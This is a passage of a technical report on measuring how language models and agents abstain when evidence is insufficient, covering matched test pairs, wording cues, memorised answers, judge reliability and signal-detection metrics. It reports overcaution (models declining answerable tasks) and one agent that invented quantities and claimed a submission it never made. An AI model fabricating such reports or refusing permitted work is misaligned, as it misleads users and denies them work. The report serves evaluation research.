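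Even when the supporting passage was present, the models failed to attempt an answer 21.5% of the time if the other nine passages were random and 25% of the time if they came from BM25, a standard keyword search. The difference in this rate between the sufficient and insufficient versions was therefore about 74 points with random passages and 49 with BM25 passages, a third smaller. Testing with only random passages would have overestimated how well these models recognise when search results lack the necessary evidence.

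A near miss may still contain the answer because it is close to the topic. Franzone and colleagues therefore removed every passage from the same part of the law book as the supporting one. For example, if section 5.7.3 answered the question, they also removed section 5.7.11. Some of the apparent over-claims may still be good answers based on a passage elsewhere in the book.

Agents have to find evidence spread over files, databases and tools. *AgentAbstain* treats a task as a request, an environment and a set of tools, and the two versions in each of its 263 pairs differ in exactly one of these. In one task, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft before summarising it. The file's record lists the version as 2024, but the official register lists it as 2025. In other pairs, a required tool is missing.

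On average, the 17 models handled both versions correctly in 67% of the pairs with a missing tool but only 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, so a test that includes both kinds of gap should report them separately. Some of the benchmark's other categories concern actions that are risky even when the agent has all the facts, and a test of abstention due to insufficient evidence should leave those out.

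An agent can also fail because it never looks where the problem would show up. In the categories where the problem can be discovered only during the work, agents had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures and continued anyway. Only these cases are clearly failures to act on the evidence, so a tester should record what the agent had seen before it continued.

### Surface cues

Even when the questions in a pair differ in their evidence, their wording can also reveal which one is unanswerable. Critics have objected that SelfAware's unanswerable questions are easy to recognise by their type. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words in each SelfAware question, ignoring their order, and it separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87.

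AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier only counts words, so its AUROC of 0.87 means that a model could do well on SelfAware by responding to vocabulary, without judging whether a question can be answered.

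Wagner ran the same classifier on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Both kinds of question came from the same forum and period, and the classifier separated them with an AUROC of only 0.59. CREPE tests whether a model notices a false assumption rather than missing evidence, but the result shows that natural questions can come close to passing this audit.

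The cue also affected the measurements of the models. Wagner trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate the two kinds of question. The probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware across five small and medium-sized models, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE. Part of this drop may come from the change of task, but testing only on SelfAware would still have made the signal look much stronger than it was on natural questions.

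This makes a word-count classifier a useful audit for any new set of pairs:

- Train it on some of the items and test it on the rest, keeping all versions of an item on the same side of the split.
- Give it the evidence as well as the question, along with simple features such as length and the number of digits.
- Repeat the training with the labels shuffled, to learn how far above 0.5 the AUROC rises by chance in a set of that size.
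- If the real figure is clearly higher, look at the words that the classifier relied on most and rewrite the items.

Both versions in a matched pair have the same question, so a classifier that sees only the question can't score above 0.5. The evidence can still contain cues. If every question were about an arrival time and every insufficient version omitted the crossing time, a classifier could identify the insufficient versions by the absence of the word "minutes". The second question about the café removes this cue, because the notice without "minutes" is then sufficient as often as it is insufficient.

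The length of the replies can also be a cue when a second model has to choose the better of two. In the pairs where Franzone and colleagues preferred an abstention to an unsupported answer, the abstention averaged about 12 tokens and the answer about 104. A judge that always picked the shorter reply would have seemed very good at recognising weak evidence.

### Memory

A model may answer the insufficient version correctly because it already knows the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions whose context was insufficient. They counted a context as sufficient if it supported some plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds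 that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Memory probably explains most, but not all, of these correct answers. Models still got some questions right after the researchers excluded the ones that models could answer without context. Some of the remaining questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess would often be right. In others, the context supplied part of the reasoning and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question depended on knowing that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

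Such answers are hard to score because a remembered answer may be true and well founded even if it breaks an instruction to use only the evidence. A tester learns more by choosing facts that the model can't remember. Invented facts are the safest, and recent ones work until a model has trained on them. The RepLiQA dataset uses documents written for it about things not found on the web, though this protection weakens once the documents are published.

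Invented names have to appear in both versions, because unfamiliarity alone can make a model abstain, as with PhantomBench's invented concepts. Wagner also tried a set in which the unanswerable questions were about invented countries and the answerable ones were about well-known real countries. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, was less confident on the questions with invented names, and its ordinary output confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.56 on SelfAware.

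A tester can also change the names in an existing question. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the people, places and organisations in a question and its evidence with invented ones, keeping the relations between them. They then translate the model's new answer back into the original names and check whether it matches the original answer. One question asks which position Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" when the player was called Gareth Bale or Elian Voss, but replied that there was no information when he was called Orin Vael or Casen Drel.

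Changing names doesn't change the amount of evidence, so it can check whether the model is answering from memory but can't create an insufficient version. To create one, the tester has to change a relation, for example by replacing "the crossing takes 35 minutes" with "the crossing costs 35 crowns".

The replacement names should be invented. With invented names, GPT-5.1's translated answers matched its original ones 80% of the time when the passage supported the answer and 22% of the time when it only mentioned the right names. With the names of real people and places, the figures were 69% and 48%. The model probably already had associations with the real names, which made supported and unsupported answers harder to tell apart.

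If the facts have to be real and well known, the remaining safeguard is to ask the questions without any evidence and require the model to answer. Letting it abstain would hide which answers it already knows. In one comparison by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no context, which doesn't show that it knew none of the answers. The tester should repeat the run a few times, as with any forced-answer control, and drop the questions that the model keeps getting right.

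### Wrong labels

The last kind of failure is an "insufficient" version that contains the answer, or a "sufficient" one that doesn't. In either case the test penalises a model for responding correctly. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, built a detector of unanswerable questions and examined cases it had apparently got wrong. The dataset's label was wrong in 26% of them. Since the detector agreed with the labels about five times in six, this suggests that roughly 4% of all labels were wrong, plus any errors the detector shared. SQuAD 2.0's creators found a similar rate when they checked their own labels.

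An example from Lavi and colleagues shows how such errors arise. The question is which county the chess player Ye Rongguang was born in, and it is labeled "answerable". According to the printed excerpt, he was born in Wenzhou, and a church stood in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. Unless the full passage contains more, nothing connects his birth to Yongjia County. The question comes from a dataset that joins simple questions into longer ones, and a link that looks sound in each simple question can fail in the combined one.

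The most direct check is to ask people to answer the insufficient version before they see the full one. If they agree on an answer, the author has probably left in a clue. If they can't answer, the text may not settle the question, or the question may just be difficult. Asking for two different answers that both fit every sentence helps distinguish these cases. For the shortened ferry notice, 10:00 and 10:30 both fit. A checker who can find only one answer should send the item back to its author. People should also answer the sufficient version to confirm that it can be solved.

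A second model can do some of this work more cheaply. *AgentAbstain* used a model from a different developer to search for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should abstain. It also ran the intended steps of each "should act" version to make sure the task could be completed. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94%, 96% and 98% of them well designed.

Model checkers also make mistakes. The best one Joren and colleagues tried agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult items. At that rate, labeling both versions of 200 pairs would produce about 28 errors in 400 labels. Majmudar and Filatova asked three models whether the 46 puzzles that had lost an essential example could still be solved. Gemini judged 33 of them unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT 23. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts that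 appear elsewhere, and a score based on whole words doesn't detect this.

The models in that check were also given the original puzzle and its answers. An answer often looks easy to derive once it is known, so a second model, like a human checker, should see only the insufficient version. If the model still gives the original answer, a person should review the item to determine whether that answer came from a clue in the text, the model's training data or a guess.

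## Asking the question and deciding what counts as abstaining

Once a pair of versions has passed its checks, the tester needs a prompt and a rule for deciding which replies count as abstaining. Changing either one can move the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by tens of percentage points, even if the evidence stays the same. The table lists the main choices about the prompt and the runs.

| Choice | Effect on hits | Effect on false alarms | Suggested default |
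|---|---|---|---|
| List "cannot tell" as an option | Probably more | More | Same format for both versions |
| Add a general warning to be careful | More | More | Neutral wording |
| Name the exact condition for abstaining | More | Unknown | Name it, and measure the cost |
| Show both versions in one session | Probably fewer if the full version comes first | Hard to predict | A new session for each version |
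| Keep the abstention option in one place | Up or down, if the model favours a position | The same | Random order, shared by the pair |
| Run each version once | More noise | More noise | At least three runs |

### An explicit option or free text

A program can score an explicit option to abstain, and including the option makes clear to the model that abstaining is allowed, but it also reminds the model that the answer may be missing. With free text, the model has to raise the problem unprompted, which is closer to ordinary use, but someone has to interpret the replies.

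Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" (or "Uncertain") to the choices "True" and "False" on 1,000 solvable logic problems. The three models, all smaller commercial ones, chose the added option on 34.5% of these problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 60%. On 600 other problems, whose facts didn't settle the conclusion, they chose it 85.1% of the time. That is about 51 points more often, so their abstention was far from indiscriminate.

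The drop in accuracy makes the option look worse than it was, because wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of the problems to 6%. The models were right on about 91% of the problems they attempted. The supplier ran the models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that these models performed very differently from the public versions. The figures show how large a format effect can be, but they are a poor guide to how the public versions perform.

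The same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on four-option exam questions. Relabelling "True", "False" and "Unknown" as A, B and C hardly changed the results on the logic problems, so the lettering doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of question. The reason may be that "unknown" is a normal verdict on a logic problem, whereas an exam question normally has an answer. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of question may not apply to another.

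Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown". They conclude that an extra option triggers abstention whatever its label means. But the models were still instructed to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so they could infer that "Triangular" meant "undetermined". A cleaner experiment would also have removed "undetermined" from the instruction.

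### The wording of the instruction

Kim and Jung removed the correct option from mathematics questions and compared three instructions. The first gave only the scoring rule, the second also told the model to abstain if uncertain, and the third told it to abstain if no listed option was correct. The table shows how often four of the models still picked a wrong option on questions they could reliably solve.

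| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if uncertain | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Telling the models to abstain if uncertain helped only a little or hurt, while naming the condition helped all of them. A model that can solve the problem may not be uncertain about the mathematics, so that instruction gives it no reason to check whether its answer is on the list. The standard deviations across three runs were at most 1.4 points, much smaller than the gains from naming the condition.

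A suitable instruction for the ferry notice would be "If the notice does not settle the question, reply that you cannot tell." This states when to abstain without recommending caution. More general permission can cause more false alarms. In *AgentAbstain*, one sentence allowing the agent to ask or decline raised Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate from 19% to 29%. The more specific instruction may also raise the rate, which the tester can check using the version of the notice that settles the question.

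### Earlier turns and separate sessions

Both versions need the same prompt, word for word, including any earlier turns in the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* first recorded wrong answers that four open-weight models gave without any evidence. It then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, along with passages that were on topic but didn't contain the right answer.

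In this set-up, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose 41 points when the user insisted, and Gemma's fell 32 points after a confident assistant turn. Without the planted answer, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. After the confident turn, it no longer abstained on 193 of them, and it repeated the planted answer on 160 of those.

The researchers caution that replies such as "I cannot confirm that" may have inflated the rise for gpt-oss. The insisting version also changed both the speaker and the wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

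The prompt's wording may affect the result even when it is the same in both versions. When the passages did contain the answer, the insisting user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate only from 0.4% to 8.3%, so the model's shift was about 33 points larger with the insisting user than without. A tester should therefore report the exact prompt along with any shift.

Gemma's result is also a reason to test each version in a separate session. If a model reads the full ferry notice and answers "10:15", that confident answer and the crossing time are both still in the conversation when it gets the shortened notice. The reverse order is no better, because the added sentence shows the model what was missing.

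A forced-answer control needs a fresh session for the same reason. Ling and colleagues reran the problems the model had abstained on in the original conversation, where they told it to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and said the problem could be reasoned out. The accuracy they recovered therefore comes from a second attempt with encouragement.

The order of the options mattered much less. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, moving "Unknown" between first, second and third place changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. But some models strongly prefer a particular position, as LLaVA did the first option in VisionTrap, and randomising the order is easy. If both versions of a pair use the same random order, they differ only in the evidence.

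### A scoring rubric

Studies classify hedged replies differently. *AbstentionBench* instructs its automated judge to count high uncertainty as abstention, and a reply with enough caveats can qualify. The search-agent study puts some hedged replies in a separate category, "no single answer". "Probably 10:15" could therefore count as abstention in one study and not in another.

A workable rule is to ask whether someone who read only the reply would come away with one answer to the question. The examples below apply this rule to the shortened ferry notice and include some cases for agents.

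| Case | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | "Probably 10:15, but check with the operator." | Definite answer |
| Conditional answer | "10:15 if the crossing takes 35 minutes, but I can't tell how long it takes." | Abstention |
| Partial answer | "It leaves at 9:40. I can't tell when it arrives." | Abstention |
| Clarifying question | "How long does the crossing take?" | Abstention |
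| Action, then a warning | The agent books a taxi for 10:15, then mentions that the crossing time is missing | Definite answer |
| Silence | The agent stops without booking the taxi or explaining why | Silent halt, counted separately |
| Empty output | The reply is blank, or the run ends in an error or at a length limit | Failure, counted separately |
| Wrong reason | "I can't tell, because the notice doesn't name the port." | Abstention, with a flag |

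The same rules apply to the full notice, where a clarifying question about the crossing time counts as a false alarm. "I can't confirm that" counts as an abstention only if the reply gives no answer, so "I can't confirm 10:30, because the ferry arrives at 10:15" counts as an answer.

An abstention that gives a wrong reason should still count as a hit, because the model did avoid over-claiming. The tester should also report what share of the hits identify the missing fact. A plausible stated reason is, by itself, weak evidence of why the model abstained. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained on problems that contained enough information to solve, the models cited insufficient information in at least 94.6% of cases.

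Empty outputs need to be counted separately because they can look like extreme caution. In one part of the search-agent study, the model Nemotron was given the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it still searched until it reached its limit and then returned nothing. Scoring those runs as abstentions would have given it a false-alarm rate of at least 37%, even though it never answered that the evidence was insufficient.

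*AgentAbstain* leaves such runs out of its scores. In 77 of the 83 excluded runs, the agent had run out of turns. Counting them all as failures barely changed the ranking of the models, but GPT-4o, which had 25 affected pairs, fell from 33.3% to 30.5% in paired accuracy (the share of pairs with both versions handled correctly). Publishing the number of failures lets readers check whether leaving them out inflates a model's score.

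### How much silent halts can matter

*AgentAbstain* checks both what the agent did and what it said. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took none of the actions it should have avoided, but also didn't decline, ask a question or point out the problem. The benchmark gives no credit for these runs, because the user learns nothing about what went wrong.

The researchers also calculated the scores with full credit for silent halts. Kimi K2.5's paired accuracy rose by 24 points, from 33.5% to 57.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose by only 5 points. On the versions that called for abstention, Kimi's score rose from 52.1% to 90.6%, moving it from thirteenth place among the 17 models to first. Giving silent halts half credit left the overall ranking almost unchanged.

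There are good reasons not to give Kimi full credit. It had the lowest score of all the models, 64%, on the versions where it should have acted. That score rose to 81% when the researchers connected it to its tools through different software, so some of its halts may have been technical stalls.

The silent-halt category can also hide over-claims. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash lacked a tool it needed to check emergency supplies. It called no tools, invented the quantities and reported a submission it had never made. Because it neither took the forbidden action nor declined, the benchmark's rule would apparently class this as a silent halt. A tester should read a sample of the silent halts and count them on both versions. If they are equally common on both, they aren't evidence that the model noticed a gap.

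### Checking the automated scorer

String matching takes little compute but can show an effect that doesn't exist. In a small test reported in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, it scored 154 of 400 answers as right when no wrong answer had been planted, and none of 400 when one had. All 800 answers were actually right. The prompt had asked for source markers, the scoring program treated a marker as part of the answer, and the model added markers more often when the wrong answer was present.

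A language model can judge free text more flexibly, but it needs checking against people:

1. Sample replies from every model and from both versions of the questions.
2. Have at least two people apply the rubric independently. Show them the question and the reply, but hide the evidence, the model's name, the expected response and the judge's label.
3. Measure how often the people agree with one another.
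4. Compare the judge with the majority label, separately for sufficient and insufficient evidence.
5. If the rubric needs changing, revise it and repeat the check on new replies.

The judge should not see the expected response either. A judge told that the model should have abstained may count an ambiguous reply as abstention, but count a similar reply as an answer when told that the model should have answered. That would raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate, making the model look better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence than it is.

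In *AgentAbstain*, the prompt for the judge, GPT-5.4, did include the expected behaviour, with a warning to rely mainly on the reply. The judge still agreed closely with people. Three of the benchmark's authors labelled 200 replies and were unanimous on 91.5% of them. The judge differed from their majority on four, each time labelling a reply as an abstention when the majority had not. Three outside annotators then labelled 80 more replies and were unanimous on 93.8%, and the judge differed from them on two. About 32% of the first 200 replies were abstentions, so a judge that never labelled a reply as an abstention would still have agreed on about 68%.

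These figures support the judge, but the researchers don't mention blinding when they describe the labelling. If the annotators also knew the expected behaviour, they may have leaned the same way as the judge on ambiguous replies, and their agreement wouldn't reveal this bias. The researchers did find that telling the judge which category of problem a task belonged to changed about 1.5% of its labels, but that doesn't measure the effect of telling it whether the agent should abstain.

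The choice of judge also affects the scores. On human-labelled replies, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority label 97.1% of the time, GLM-5 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 87.7%. The same set of Gemini 3.1 Pro replies had a paired accuracy of 55.1% with Haiku as judge and 64.2% with GLM-5. A tester who uses a different judge for each model tested could mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between the models.

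In the search-agent study, the judges did not see the model's name or the experimental condition, and a model never judged its own replies alone. Two judges agreed on 94.4% of a shared sample, but they could both have made the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels independently.

### Running each version more than once

The same model can abstain on a question in one run and answer it in the next. *AgentAbstain* measured this by running its full set of tasks three times with two models. The table shows how often a task's outcome, pass or fail, was not the same in all three runs.

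| Model | Should act | Should abstain | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.6% | 16.2% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 37.3% | 33.1% |

Both models were less consistent when they should have abstained. The researchers had set Kimi's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, so even that setting doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In a smaller check, they ran Gemini 3 Flash twice, also at temperature zero, and 2.4% of the outcomes flipped between runs when it should have acted, compared with 8.0% when it should have abstained.

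Many of these flips cancelled out in the totals. GPT-5.5's paired accuracy was 52.6%, 53.5% and 55.1% in its three runs, and Kimi's was 33.5%, 34.0% and 36.8%. GPT-5.5 still had inconsistent results on 50 pairs, while it passed 113 every time and failed 88 every time. One run can therefore give a reasonable overall score, but it doesn't reliably show how a model will do on a particular question.

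Averaging the results of repeated runs for each version doesn't bias either rate. Counting a version as an abstention if the model abstained in any of three runs raises both rates, so a model that abstained at random half the time would appear to abstain on 87.5% of the questions.

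## Measuring discrimination separately from readiness to abstain

Repeated runs produce a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each model. Published tests combine these rates in different ways, and some combinations give a good score to a model that abstains on nearly everything.

### One example, several measures

Suppose two models each read 100 items with insufficient evidence and 100 with sufficient evidence. Model A abstains on 90 of the insufficient items and 80 of the sufficient ones. Model B abstains on 50 of the insufficient items and 10 of the sufficient ones. Model A abstains on almost everything. Model B misses half of the insufficient items, but when it abstains, the evidence is usually insufficient. The table also includes a policy of always abstaining.

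| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H), also called recall | hits ÷ insufficient items | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | false alarms ÷ sufficient items | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Shift | H − F | 10 points | 40 points | 0 points |
| Precision | hits ÷ all abstentions | 0.529 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
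| Paired accuracy | pairs with both versions right ÷ all pairs | 10–20% | 40–50% | 0% |
| d' | z(H) − z(F) | 0.44 | 1.28 | 0 |
| c | −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | −1.06 | 0.64 | strongly negative |

The paired-accuracy figures assume that every definite answer to a sufficient item is right. They are ranges because we can't tell from the two rates which hits and right answers belong to the same pair.

Apart from recall, F1 is the only measure here that ranks A above B. It also gives A exactly the same score as a policy of always abstaining. The formula includes hits, false alarms and over-claims, but leaves out answers given when the evidence is sufficient, of which B has 90 and A only 20.

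The same thing happens with real models. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could tell when an action was warranted. On their data, always answering "Yes" gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The model phi-4 was more accurate, at 64%, but its F1 was only 0.57.

F1 also depends on the mix of items. If only one item in ten has insufficient evidence and both models keep their hit and false-alarm rates, F1 falls to 0.42 for B and 0.20 for A, so B is now well ahead. B's precision also falls, from 83% to 36%, because there are many more chances for a false alarm.

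Some studies use macro-F1, which averages the F1 for abstaining and the F1 for answering. On the half-and-half test, it correctly ranks B (0.69) above A (0.49). But if nine items in ten have insufficient evidence, A again scores higher, with 0.55 against 0.47. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies how a model judges whether damaged buildings are safe, likewise warns that when a benchmark contains many unsafe buildings, a model that calls buildings unsafe more readily can gain in recall, accuracy and macro-F1 without distinguishing safe from unsafe ones any better.

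### The picture behind d' and c

Signal detection theory assumes that each item produces a "something is missing" signal in the model, and that the model abstains when the signal's strength passes a threshold. A complete notice may produce a stronger signal than a notice with a gap, so the two kinds of item form overlapping bell curves on a graph of signal strength, with sufficient items on the left and insufficient items on the right.

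The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Applying z to a model's two rates is enough to locate its threshold.

Model B abstains on 10% of sufficient items, so its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations to the right of the centre of the sufficient curve. It abstains on half the insufficient items, so the threshold is also at the centre of the insufficient curve. The two centres are therefore 1.28 apart, and this distance is d'. The threshold is 0.64 to the right of the midpoint between the centres, and this distance is c. A positive c means that the model abstains only when the signal is fairly strong.

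For Model A, the centres are only 0.44 apart, so the model can barely distinguish the two kinds of item. Its threshold is 1.06 to the left of the midpoint between the centres, so it abstains even on weak signals.

The shift and d' can rank models differently. In the passage test by Eltahir and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B had almost the same shift, at 35 and 37 points. The larger model has a clear lead in d', at 1.18 against 0.92, because z stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Its lower false-alarm rate (11%, against 27%) raises d' by more than its lower hit rate (48%, against 62%) reduces it.

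That stretching is justified only if the bell-curve assumption holds, and nobody observes the curves directly. The shift doesn't depend on this assumption, but it is compressed when a model almost always or almost never abstains.

### Paired accuracy and its ceiling for blind policies

Suppose a policy ignores the evidence and abstains with probability p on every item. It gets a pair right only if it abstains on the insufficient version (probability p) and answers the sufficient one (probability 1 − p). Its expected paired accuracy is therefore at most p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half. Always abstaining and always answering both score 0%. *AgentAbstain* uses this ceiling as a baseline. The ceiling makes paired accuracy much harder to inflate than F1.

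The 25% ceiling holds only if the model is given the two versions in separate sessions. A model given both together could abstain on one at random and answer the other, getting half the pairs right on average without using the evidence. A model can also score above 25% by luck on a small test.

Paired accuracy has a different weakness, because it falls when a model can't do the task. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had almost the same d' on *AgentAbstain* (1.29 and 1.28) and similar values of c (0.53 and 0.58), but their paired accuracies were 33.5% and 41.8%. The difference comes from the tasks the agents should have carried out, of which Kimi completed 64% and MiniMax 84%. The published d' and c imply that both declined only about one in nine of these tasks, so most of Kimi's failures weren't abstentions. When different software connected Kimi to its tools, its paired accuracy rose to 45.4%,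 mostly because it completed more tasks.

To separate the two abilities, *AgentAbstain* also reports how often a model correctly abstains on one version of a pair when it completed the other. Kimi scores slightly higher than MiniMax on this measure, 53% to 50%. But the measure is a hit rate on a subset of the pairs. A policy that abstained at random on 90% of items would score about 90%, so the measure should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

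A model's criterion also affects its paired accuracy. If a model has a d' of 1.5, answers every sufficient item correctly when it doesn't abstain, and has independent results on the two versions, then with a neutral criterion (c = 0) it gets both versions right in about 60% of pairs. With c at 0.75, it discriminates equally well but gets both right in only 47%.

The independence assumption is reasonable for *AgentAbstain*, where success on one version of a pair was nearly unrelated to success on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.1% of the tasks it should have completed and 79.0% of those it should have declined. If these results were independent, its paired accuracy would be 60.1%, close to the actual 59.1%. When the results are this close to independent, paired accuracy is a convenient summary of the two rates but adds little information.

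### Seventeen agents compared

*AgentAbstain* reports d' and c for 17 models from the first half of 2026 and earlier. A hit is an abstention on a task the agent should decline, so c has the same direction as in this report.

| Model | d' | c | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 53.0% |
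| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 40.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 49.4% |
| GLM-5 | 1.44 | 0.35 | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 48.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.33 | 0.36 | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 33.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 40.1% |
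| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 33.3% |

The models differ in discrimination as well as in how readily they act. If they differed only in readiness, they would all have about the same d', but d' ranges from 0.99 to 2.06, and the confidence intervals for the lowest and highest values don't overlap.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar d' values (1.78 and 1.73) but very different criteria (0.47 and 0.01). These figures imply that GPT-5.5 abstained on about 66% of the tasks it should have declined and 9% of those it should have carried out, while Opus abstained on about 80% and 19%. A user would probably prefer Opus if a wrong action would hurt them more than an unnecessary question, and GPT-5.5 if it would hurt them less.

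Gemini 3 Flash shows how much a model's criterion can obscure its ability to discriminate. It has the fifth-highest d', but twelve models have a higher paired accuracy. Its c of 0.85 is the highest in the table, so it acted in many cases where its signal for abstaining was probably above average. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the tasks it should have done at a rate within half a percentage point of Flash's, but it correctly declined 20.7 percentage points more often.

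These values cover all of *AgentAbstain*'s tasks, which involve risky actions as well as missing and conflicting evidence. The calculation also counts silent halts as not abstaining, which lowers the hit rate of models such as Kimi.

### FLIPACT's computed scale

Dong and colleagues compared two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on tool use. The models had almost equal accuracy (about 0.65), but their c values were +0.76 and −0.64, respectively. These figures imply that Gemma called the tool in about 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, while Phi called it in about 86% and 58%, respectively.

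Dong and colleagues count acting as the response, so their positive c means reluctance to act. Counting abstaining instead would leave d' unchanged and reverse the sign of c. Gemma's c would then be −0.76, which means it abstains readily. Comparing published criteria therefore requires knowing which response the researchers counted.

A criterion calculated from two classes of question also has no fixed zero, because the midpoint between the curves depends on which questions the benchmark contains. To get a fixed zero, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT (October 2026), a set of 1,880 questions about using a tool to return something to its normal state. A rule, rather than a person or a model, computes how strongly the facts favour acting.

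One group of questions concerns a room that is either very dry (−2 on a moisture scale) or dangerously wet (+3), where 0 is normal. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier removes 3. The score for an action is how much closer it brings the room to 0:

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | −2 to 0, score +2, "Yes" | −2 to −5, score −3, "No" |
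| Dangerously wet room (+3) | +3 to +5, score −2, "No" | +3 to 0, score +3, "Yes" |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, and only the state of the room determines which tool to use. The wording doesn't help predict the answer either. A word-based classifier performed at chance (AUROC 0.498) on situations with tools it hadn't seen.

For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "Yes" replies at each score:

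P(Yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures discrimination. The crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches 50%, measures the criterion. A positive τ means the model replies "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. With extended reasoning off, the researchers could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of these had a positive τ.

The replies varied with the sign of the score but not with its size. The table gives the median share of "Yes" replies across those 21 models.

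| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" replies | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of "Yes" answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model answered "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Models accepted helpful actions about as often as actions that left things no better. All the questions scored 0 involve slight overshoots, such as an ice bath for something slightly hot. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the position of the jump could come from their rule as well as from the models.

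The insensitivity to size is also less certain than the response to sign. A question indicates the size of the problem only through words such as "slightly" or "dangerously", and the strength of the tool only through its name. When another model re-estimated the strength of 150 tools on a three-step scale, it matched the recorded value for about two-thirds of them. Such noise could hide a real but weak response to size.

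A smooth S-curve fits a step poorly, so τ needs careful interpretation. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" replies never reached 50%, so τ is only the point where the fitted curve would cross that level. τ is also almost exactly proportional to c/d', so better discrimination alone moves it towards zero. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on its sign and the ranking of models, not on its exact value.

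They also found that a criterion can partly reflect a bias toward a particular word. They reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. Four of the 16 models tested, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, still mostly answered "No", so their apparent reluctance to act was mainly a bias toward that word. An abstention test with yes-or-no replies can include the same check by asking "Does the notice settle the question?" in some runs and "Is something needed to settle the question missing?" in others.

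A tester could also remove evidence by degrees. For the question "Does the 9:40 ferry arrive before 10:30?", the ferry notice could give the crossing time as 35 minutes, 30 to 40 minutes, or 30 to 60 minutes, or leave it out. Only the first two versions settle the question. The tester could then see whether abstention rises between the second and third versions or whenever the notice becomes less exact.

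### Rates of 0% and 100%

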